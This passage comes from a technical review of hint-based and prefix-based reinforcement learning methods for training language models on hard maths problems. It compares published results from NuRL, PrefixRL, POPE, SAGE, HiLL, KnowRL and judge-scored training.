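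The threshold is 50% plus a margin for chance, but the margin is probably too small. Its formula assumes about 51 rollouts per bucket. In the default setting, only a quarter of the problems get a hint, so each bucket has about 13 rollouts, and the same level of confidence would need a threshold of about 77%. The rule can shorten a prefix but never lengthen it, so a prefix shortened because of one lucky batch can't be restored.

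Even so, the buckets worked better than a single schedule that shortened all hints at the same rate. Under that schedule, hard problems lost their hints too early, the share of unsolved problems rose again and test scores levelled off. This agrees with Beliaev's weak result for uniform decay. Xie and colleagues also searched for the shortest useful hint for each problem. This gave similar accuracy but needed 6.2 batches of candidate problems per update early in training, compared with 2.3 for the buckets.

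### When to start giving hints

Chen and colleagues tested two choices about when NuRL gives its abstract hints. Hints could begin at the start of training or after GRPO had stopped improving for more than 10 steps. They could also be given on every problem or only when every attempt in the group had failed. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on MATH 500, where plain GRPO scored 56.92%.

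| Which problems get hints | Hints from the start | Hints after GRPO levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Every problem | 53.41 | 53.09 |
| Only all-incorrect groups | 56.06 | 58.04 |

Restricting hints to failed groups mattered more than waiting to introduce them. The restriction added 2.7 points when hints were available from the start and 5.0 when they were delayed. Waiting helped only with that restriction in place. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, combining the two again scored highest of the four, at 28.28%, but only 0.3 points above plain GRPO.

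A rule that gives hints only after failure also withdraws them automatically. Once the model solves a problem in at least one of its 8 plain attempts, the hint is removed, and it returns only if the model fails all 8 again. This needs no schedule, but the trainer must generate 8 plain attempts every time it visits a problem.

The advice to wait seems to conflict with the methods of Beliaev and of Xie and colleagues, which give the most help at the beginning. The number of problems that need help may explain the difference. Beliaev trained almost entirely on hard problems, and Xie and colleagues' model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, never solved 39.7% of its problems during plain training. Early hints replace useful practice if the model would soon solve most of the failing problems through plain training; otherwise, waiting wastes computation.

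### The case that prefixes teach unaided skill

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Reuse your FLOPs* in which every training problem came with a prefix within a fixed range of lengths. The model's accuracy rose first with prefixes near those lengths, then with shorter ones, and eventually with none, which the paper calls "back-generalization". When training used only very long prefixes, accuracy without a prefix improved more slowly, but the improvement was measurable after 800 steps.

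The gains came from more than imitating the prefixes. For one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and nearly 90% of the model's continuations did too at first. The share of continuations mentioning it fell steadily during training, while a rare approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet became more common. The same changes appeared when the model attempted the problem without a prefix.

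Memorisation could still explain part of this result, because the model had practised the same problems with prefixes and had repeatedly written the ends of their solutions, including the answers. Tests on new problems are more convincing, and for those PrefixRL trained on a mixture of prefixed and plain problems. It used 1,000 problems that a Llama-3.1-8B model, already fine-tuned to reason at length, had failed 512 times. For each problem, the researchers sampled until the model produced a correct solution, cut that solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained on the three prefixed versions and the plain one.

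On AIME 2025, the model's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%, and on HMMT 2025 from 29.2% to 49.4%. The AIME result was about 12 points higher than the result from fine-tuning on the correct solutions and then applying reinforcement learning, even after counting the compute used to find those solutions. Prefixes written by Qwen3-4B worked about as well as Llama's own, so the prefixes did not have to resemble the model's usual output.

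POPE's gain in single-attempt success on its hard problems was small when the model trained on those problems alone, but much larger when Qu and colleagues added easy problems, which most real training sets would include. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tested without prefixes.

| Training problems | Hard problems, no prefixes in training | Hard problems, POPE | HMMT 2025, no prefixes in training | HMMT 2025, POPE |
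|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 37.8 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 | 14.3 | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 14.0 | 37.0 | 40.5 |

Ray interference kept the model from learning much from the hard problems when it trained without prefixes. Prefixes let it succeed on hard problems as well from the start, so it kept improving on them. On AIME 2025, an easier test, POPE's advantage shrank to 0.1 points in the largest mixture (62.0% against 61.9%).

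Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same prefixes followed by its own correct continuations. The fine-tuned model solved only 5.1% of the hard problems with one attempt. The prefixes were therefore much more useful as starting points for reinforcement learning than as text to imitate.

They attribute the transfer to rechecking, which lets the model learn to continue from points it can also reach without the prefix. *Reuse your FLOPs* argues that rechecking is not the whole explanation, because the plain and prefixed attempts changed strategy together, sometimes towards ideas that were not in the prefix. It attributes the transfer to internal representations that both kinds of attempt share.

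### What separates transfer from dependence

However, removing the hints lowered QuestA models' success on their training problems by up to 27 points, and in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments PrefixRL did no better than GRPO with two small Qwen2.5 models. The methods differ in several ways at once, but a few comparisons help identify which differences matter.

Masking hints is not enough. Xie and colleagues masked the hints in every run and varied the share of problems without a hint. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B-Base's single-attempt accuracy on three years of AIME and its average pass@2048.

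| Share of problems without a hint | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Average | Average pass@2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.7 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 68.9 |
| 25% | 12.3 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 68.9 |
| 50% | 13.1 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 70.0 |
| 75% | 13.2 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 11.4 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 65.6 |

Giving a hint on every problem was worse than giving none, even though the hints became shorter as the model improved. The best result came from leaving three-quarters of the problems plain, without hints. This is the clearest evidence for mixing in plain problems, although each AIME has only 30 questions. In the pass@2048 column, however, the model that always had hints solved more problems than the one that never had any, though it was less likely to produce a solution on the first attempt.

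A low share of all-incorrect groups does not guarantee transfer either. Xie and colleagues compared their method with BREAD, which lengthens the prefix when the model fails. Early in training, only 8.3% of problems went unsolved under BREAD, compared with 56.1% under their method. But BREAD kept using long prefixes, and the model's progress without them later stalled. BREAD averaged 8.4% on the three AIME tests, against 9.8% for their method.

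The choice of problems may explain why the model in *Reuse your FLOPs* improved on plain problems without ever training on one. Every problem in that experiment was very hard for the model, so it would have learned little from them without a prefix. Xie and colleagues instead trained on a general dataset, and in their run without plain problems, even the easy ones started with 90% of a solution. NuRL's results fit this explanation, since hints did harm when given on every problem but helped when given on failed ones.

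The models also differed. PrefixRL and POPE did best with models that write long solutions and often go back over earlier steps, behavior that Qu and colleagues consider essential to the transfer. The Qwen2.5 models in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison reason more briefly. No experiment has varied the kind of model while keeping the problems and hints the same, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the models.

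Removing all hints at the end of training looks useful but not decisive. It added about 3 points in Beliaev's experiments, while QuestA gained nothing from a final stage without hints. AdaPrefix-GRPO withdraws much of its hinting before the final stage, because it shortens prefixes as the model improves and removes them from the easiest fifth of the problems midway through training. Training that already includes many problems without hints may gain little from a separate final stage.

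The content of the hint matters too. Among answer-level hints, the favourable results come from opening steps, which leave some reasoning for the model to do. The bare answer did the most damage in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. Its strength also can't be adjusted, because there is no useful way to show half of it. In Zou and colleagues' simulator, for example, the key gave a success rate $p$ of 98.1%, where $p(1-p)$ is 0.019, less than a tenth of its maximum.

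## Use the answer without showing it

A trainer can use a known answer without putting it in the prompt. A model can use the answer to write a more general hint, or a judge can use it to score unaided attempts. Most of these methods beat plain GRPO by roughly 1 to 5 points in published comparisons. They usually take more compute than solution prefixes, because a model has to write, test or score something for every hard problem. The hints are also often less abstract than their name suggests.

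### Write a general hint from the answer

NuRL prepares its abstract hints before training. Chen and colleagues first give the model a problem with its answer and ask it to explain why the answer is right. They then show it that explanation, tell it to act as a tutor, and ask for a short hint about the core concept, with no detailed steps, calculations or final answer. The model writes eight hints per problem, and the trainer draws from them at random whenever every attempt in a group fails. In a second version, o4-mini, a much stronger OpenAI model, writes the hints. The table gives average accuracy on six tests of maths, science and general reasoning, with no hints in the prompt.

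| Model | GRPO | NuRL, own hints | NuRL, o4-mini's hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.87 | 37.49 | 39.31 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 42.63 | 44.38 | 45.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.31 | 80.10 | 80.68 |

The model's own hints added between 0.79 and 1.75 points on average, and o4-mini's added up to 3.44. Extra sampling can't explain this, since GRPO used 16 rollouts per problem throughout, while NuRL used 8 and took another 8 only after a failure. However, nearly half of Llama's gain from its own hints came from a single test of 250 questions about dates. Qwen's gain may be small because only 1,937 of the 8,316 training problems remained after the researchers dropped those it always solved.

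It isn't clear whether o4-mini's hints worked better because they contain better ideas or because they reveal more. One printed problem asks for the probability that two dice, showing $a$ and $b$, give a line $bx + ay = 1$ that cuts the unit circle in a chord no longer than $4\sqrt{2}/3$. The model's own hint is to recall that the chord's length depends on the line's distance from the centre. o4-mini's hint gives formulas for the distance, $d = 1/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and the length, $2\sqrt{1-d^2}$, and suggests counting the pairs. The model then only has to simplify the condition to $a^2+b^2 \le 9$ and count the rolls that satisfy it, which are 4 of the 36. If this example is typical, part of the extra gain came from revealing more of the solution.

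Chen and colleagues also report that NuRL raises the upper limit of what Llama can solve, measured by pass@1024. Neither GRPO nor NuRL raised it on MATH 500, where the untrained model already scored near the maximum. Pass@1024 rose from 86.4% to 94.0% on the date questions and from 63.6% to 69.7% on GPQA-Diamond. The starting figures appear to be GRPO's, because the untrained model scored 85.4% and 67.2%. NuRL therefore solved only about five more of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions than the untrained model did.

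With o4-mini's hints, pass@1024 on GPQA rose from 67.2% to 95.2%. But random guessing would score almost 100% on these multiple-choice questions. The model scored only 67.2% before because it kept giving the same wrong answers to about a third of them, so the increase could reflect more varied answers as much as new knowledge of science.

Wang and colleagues use shorter hints. They give Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct the problem and the answer, and it writes one sentence, ideally under 20 words, that contains the key insight but none of the specific numbers. The next table shows average accuracy on four maths benchmarks. The last column adds their modified objective, which gives less weight to updates with low affinity.

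| Model | GRPO | Best answer-level method | Abstract hints | Abstract hints, modified objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9 | 40.8 | 42.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 12.8 |

The comparison with answer-level methods is fairer than the one with GRPO, because GRPO got no help from the 72-billion-parameter model. Abstract hints alone beat the better of BREAD and LUFFY by a modest 1.3 and 1.8 points on the two Qwen models and by a negligible 0.2 points on Llama. Accuracy at first rose more slowly than under GRPO and sped up only after about 100 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this slow start to the model having to learn how to use the hints.

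Wang and colleagues compute the gradient on the plain prompt, but an experiment by Liao and colleagues suggests that this may lower accuracy even with abstract hints. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard problems with hints that the model wrote itself. It scored 59.2% on six maths benchmarks when the hint stayed in the prompt for the update, and 56.5% when the hint was removed. Wang and colleagues' method might also do better if it kept the hint, but they don't report a version that does.

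### Keep the hints in step with the model

As a model improves during training, a hint written beforehand can become too strong or address a mistake the model no longer makes. SAGE, the self-hinting method of Liao and colleagues, has the current model write new hints during training. Given the reference solution, the model writes hints at three levels, from a bare mention of the key concept to substantial guidance. When every attempt in a group fails, the trainer tries the levels from weakest to strongest and stops at the first one that produces a success.

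SAGE-LIGHT, a version that uses less compute, samples from only one level per visit. It raises a problem's level by one if the success rate on the previous pass was below 35%, but it never lowers the level, so a problem that has received a hint keeps getting one.

Rewriting the hints during training seems to help. On 4,500 problems that Qwen3-4B had never solved in an earlier run, 400 steps of training with level 2 hints gave 58.3% when the model kept rewriting them and 55.4% when it wrote them all beforehand. Preparing ten different hints per problem in advance closed only about a third of that gap, so most of the benefit didn't come from variety.

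*Scaf-GRPO* (2025) also uses graded hints, running from general concepts to concrete steps, but a stronger outside model writes them. HiLL goes further than SAGE and trains a second model to write hints. Xia and colleagues start the writer from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and run this routine whenever all 8 plain rollouts fail:

1. The writer sees the problem, one of the failed attempts and the reference solution, and writes four hints.
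2. The model being trained makes 8 attempts with each valid hint.
3. Each hint gets a reward, and the rollouts from the best one replace the failed group.
4. GRPO updates both models, treating the four hints as the writer's group.

A hint that breaks the format or gives away the answer gets a reward of -0.2. Any other hint gets

$$P_{\text{mixed}} \times e^{-\max(r,\,0)/0.3},$$

where $P_{\text{mixed}}$ is the chance of a mixed group at the success rate just measured, and $r$ is the hint's reliance per token. The first factor rewards hints that restore a training signal. The second favours hints whose correct solutions the model might also have written unaided.

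The second factor, which depends on reliance, is weaker than it looks. A hint with 4 successes out of 8 has a $P_{\text{mixed}}$ of 0.99, and a hint with 1 success has 0.66. For the hint with 1 success to earn a higher reward, the other hint's reliance must be higher by at least $0.3 \times \ln(0.99/0.66) \approx 0.12$ per token. Over a 500-token solution that adds up to about 62, ten times the minimum reliance of a hint that raises success from 0.1% to 50%. The term can still influence the writer when several hints succeed equally often, because GRPO compares the four rewards with each other, so even a small difference ranks them.

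SAGE and HiLL used the same 15,000 training problems, so their results fit in one table. Accuracy is the average over six maths benchmarks, measured without hints, and time is relative to GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Who writes the hints | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nobody | 21.9 | 41.1 | 1.0 |
| Scaf-GRPO | GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| SAGE-LIGHT | The model itself | 23.0 | 41.9 | 1.2 |
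| SAGE | The model itself | 23.9 | 42.3 | 2.3 |
| HiLL without the reliance term | A trained writer | 23.7 | 42.7 | not reported |
| HiLL | A trained writer | 24.6 | 44.2 | 2.6 |

The reliance term added 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Xia and colleagues tried three strengths of the penalty on Llama, and all three beat the version without it. That makes it more likely that the term helps, though they took all the other rows of the table from the SAGE paper and didn't rerun those methods. HiLL's training steps also take longer when there are more failures. On Llama, which fails more often, each step took 3.8 times as long as GRPO's.

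GRPO was not given the extra time in these comparisons. On Qwen, it could have run for 1,300 steps, or used much larger groups, in the time HiLL took for 500 steps. SAGE-LIGHT has the best trade-off between gain and time in the table. It takes about a fifth more time than GRPO and achieves 55% of SAGE's gain on Llama and about two-thirds of it on Qwen.

It is hard to explain why Scaf-GRPO did poorly. Liao and colleagues, who ran it for this comparison, suggest that its hints reveal too much, since its rollouts had the lowest entropy of any method. But in their experiment on 4,500 hard problems, hints written by GPT-5 worked about as well as the model's own, so using a strong outside model to write hints isn't enough to harm training. Scaf-GRPO may also do poorly partly because it mixes attempts with and without hints in one group, where a success with a hint counts against the failures without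 one.

### Search for the smallest hint that works

To address the leak, Yu and colleagues' KnowRL breaks the help for each problem into separate knowledge points and keeps only the ones the problem needs. DeepSeek-R1 solves the problem, lists the mathematical principles behind the solution, and checks each one for details specific to the problem, such as its numbers, variable names or an intermediate result. The researchers rewrite by hand any point that fails the check.

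This yields about six points per problem, but giving the model all of them is not ideal. On 8,800 problems from QuestA's data, the untrained OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B scored 22.4% with no points, 26.9% with all of them and 33.5% with a selection that averaged 3.6 points. Dropping points one by one doesn't reliably find a good selection, because the points seem to depend on each other. In roughly half of the cases that Yu and colleagues examined, removing several points together gave lower accuracy than expected, even though removing any one of them alone had seemed harmless.

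Their search therefore measures accuracy with no points, with all of them, and with each one left out in turn. It discards any point whose removal gives the highest accuracy, then tries every combination of the other points that seemed harmless to remove, and keeps the best set.

Each accuracy estimate uses 256 rollouts. With six points, the first round alone needs eight estimates, or about 2,000 rollouts per problem and 18 million for the whole dataset. The training run that followed used about 6 million, not counting the groups it discarded. Sampling takes less compute than training, but this is still a lot of compute for writing hints. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates also tends to overestimate the chosen hint's accuracy. At 30% accuracy, an estimate from 256 rollouts has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points.

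KnowRL averaged 70.08% on eight maths benchmarks when tested without hints, compared with 68.58% for JustRL, a plain GRPO run from the same starting model. However, Yu and colleagues also lowered the upper clipping limit from 0.28 to 0.26 for the last 370 steps. Without that change, KnowRL averaged 68.61%, almost the same as JustRL. The two runs used different problems, so the hints may still have helped, but this comparison provides no evidence that they did. The paper's headline figure of 74.16% comes from giving the model knowledge points on the test problems, so it doesn't measure unaided skill.

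KnowRL provides some evidence on whether training with hints makes a model depend on them. Before training, selected knowledge points raised accuracy on the training problems by 11.1 points. After training, hints raised it by 12.7 points, from 64.3% to 77.0%. The benefit from hints hardly grew, while accuracy without them nearly tripled. A trainer would hope for this result, but the model may have memorised some of these problems.

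### Abstract hints can still give the answer away

A hint printed by Xia and colleagues shows how close a hint can come to showing the answer. The task is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid $ABCD$ with parallel sides $AB = 33$ and $CD = 21$ and other sides 10 and 14. The hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and includes the phrase "just above 25".

To solve the problem, take $AD = 14$ and $BC = 10$, and draw a line from $D$ parallel to $BC$ that meets $AB$ at $E$. Then $DE = 10$ and $AE = 33 - 21 = 12$, which gives the triangle in the hint. By the law of cosines,

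$$\cos A = \frac{14^2 + 12^2 - 10^2}{2 \times 14 \times 12} = \frac{240}{336} = \frac{5}{7}.$$

Applying the same law to triangle $ABD$ gives the diagonal from $B$ to $D$:

$$BD^2 = 33^2 + 14^2 - 2 \times 33 \times 14 \times \frac{5}{7} = 1{,}285 - 660 = 625.$$

So $BD$ is exactly 25, which is the answer. The other diagonal is $\sqrt{1{,}057}$, or about 32.5. The hint includes the number 12, which the model was supposed to work out, and nearly states the result. The writer's instructions prohibited specific numerical values.

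Yet attempts with this hint had a success rate of only 0.13, compared with 0.50 for a longer hint from the version without the reliance term. The longer hint describes the construction and gives the law of cosines as the method. So a hint can leak the answer and still be of little use. "Just above 25" may even have misled the model, because it rules out 25. The reliance term is unlikely to catch such a leak, because a copied number has little effect on a per-token average.

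The NuRL paper by Chen and colleagues has a similar case, a question about how much heat the electrolysis of water can absorb, with the options 237, 286, 163 and 49 kJ. The model's hint is to consider the difference between the enthalpy and the Gibbs free energy. Those quantities are 286 and 237 kJ, both among the options, and their difference is 49 kJ, the correct answer. The hint contains no numbers, so a text search for the answer would not catch it, but it reduces the question to a subtraction.

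SAGE's hint levels differ in how much of the solution they reveal. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases $b > 9$ in which $17_b$ divides $97_b$. The level 1 hint is to rewrite both numerals as expressions in $b$. The level 3 hint gives the expressions, $b+7$ and $9b+7$, with instructions to subtract 9 times the first from the second and list the divisors of the constant that is left. The model only has to compute the constant, -56, use its divisors 28 and 56 to get the bases 21 and 49, and add them to get 70. Level 3 doesn't state the answer, but it reproduces most of the reference solution and so counts as an answer-level hint.

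But more detail did not lower accuracy. The next table shows Qwen3-4B's average on six benchmarks after 200 training steps on the 4,500 hard problems. Training without hints gave 54.1%.

| Level of hint | By GPT-5 | Own hints, written beforehand | Own hints, rewritten during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 56.3 | 57.0 | 57.1 |

Level 3 did at least as well as level 1 in every column, though the differences are small enough to be noise. But in NuRL's comparison, accuracy fell as hints became more direct, and giving the bare answer caused most of the drop. The two results are consistent if a detailed method is fairly safe to give as a hint but a usable final answer is not. If so, how abstract a hint sounds matters less than whether the model can use it to score without doing the reasoning. One way to check is to ask the model to answer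 immediately, without working, and see whether the hint makes a correct answer much more likely.

### Keep the solution out of the prompt

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) prevents the model from copying the reference solution by showing it only to a judge. The model sees only the problem. The judge, a copy of the untrained model, compares each attempt with the solution and scores its progress from 1 to 5. It is told to verify the attempt, not to solve the problem or fill in missing steps.

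This can make an all-incorrect group useful for training because wrong attempts no longer all get the same reward. Suppose four attempts fail and the judge gives them scores of 1, 1, 2 and 4. Rescaling these scores to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.31, so the advantages are -0.82, -0.82, 0 and +1.63. Training then makes the attempt that got furthest more likely, even though its answer was wrong.

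A second version also scores the attempt after each section. Each later section's advantage is the change in score since the previous section, and the opening section's advantage is its own score minus the final score. For scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the advantages are -0.5, +0.25 and +0.25. The advantages within an attempt always add up to zero, so even an attempt with a perfect score throughout gets no update, and the opening section of an attempt that steadily improves gets a negative advantage.

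Xiang and colleagues use the judge to prepare a model for ordinary training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 230 steps with the judge, on problems it had failed 64 times, and then for 500 steps with the usual reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer. The model averaged 51.9% across four sets of competition problems when the judge had scored whole attempts, and 51.3% when it had scored sections. Plain GRPO in both stages gave 48.2%, and self-distillation in the first stage gave 48.8%. Scoring whole attempts was therefore good enough, and it needs only one call to the judge per attempt.

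The judge depends heavily on having the right solution. To test this, Xiang and colleagues averaged the share of wrong attempts that scored above 3 and the share of right attempts that scored below 4. A judge that ignored correctness would have an average error rate of 50%.

| Judge | Task | Right solution | No solution | Solution to another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Maths | 48.6 | 48.5 | 47.5 |
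| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 17.8 | 39.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Maths | 18.2 | 38.5 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 9.7 | 8.2 | 10.0 |

The smallest judge was useless, but the 14-billion-parameter judge was no better at maths than the 4-billion one. Some of the scores counted as errors may be right, since a wrong attempt that gets most of the way deserves a high score for progress. In programming, giving the judge the solution made no difference, probably because many different programs can be correct and the judge goes by what the code does. Running the code gives a better reward there. With an 8-billion-parameter model, first-stage training with the judge scored 41.9% on a programming benchmark, compared with 55.0% for plain GRPO. On maths, the judge did better, with 31.0% against 24.9% for GRPO.

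This design prevents the model from copying a hint or depending on one, but the model can learn to write unsound attempts that the judge scores highly, because the judge's mistakes become part of the reward. Ordinary training on final answers afterward should limit the damage. Unlike a solution prefix, the method also can't supply an idea that is missing from every attempt.

Self-distillation keeps the solution out of the model's own prompt too, but it uses the solution to set a target for every token, and that can leak. Let $r$ be a reference solution picked at random for problem $x$, let $p(\cdot\mid x,r)$ be the model's output distribution when it sees $r$, and let $q(\cdot\mid x)$ be the distribution it learns without it. Then

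$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[D(p(\cdot\mid x,r)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x))\big] = I(Y;R\mid x) + D(\bar p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\bar p$ is the average of the hinted distributions, and $I$ measures how much the output reveals about which solution the model saw. Training can shrink only the last term. The best it can do is make $q$ equal to $\bar p$, so that the model writes as if it had seen a solution. This may be why one self-distilled model appealed to a reference solution that wasn't in its prompt. The argument assumes that the problem alone doesn't determine the solution. If the dataset has only one solution per problem, $I$ is zero and the model can match its targets perfectly by memorising.

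*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) gives the reference solution a smaller role, using it only to scale the updates. The checker's verdict determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the difference that the reference makes to the token's probability determines by how much. The reference can therefore no longer make the model imitate a step from a failed attempt. It does influence which parts of a successful attempt the model learns most from, so some information from the reference still reaches the model. When every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero and scaling has no effect, so the method can improve the updates from mixed groups but can't help with a problem that the model never solves.

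Le, Hua and Chawla, who measured how far QuestA models depended on their hints, try to keep the effect of a hint when the model works without one. Their method, ASH, uses a steering vector, which shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it writes. ASH raises pass@8 by about 2 points. New problems come without solutions, so the vector can't contain the missing steps for them. At most, it can reproduce what hints have in common, such as pushing the model towards a more productive way of working.
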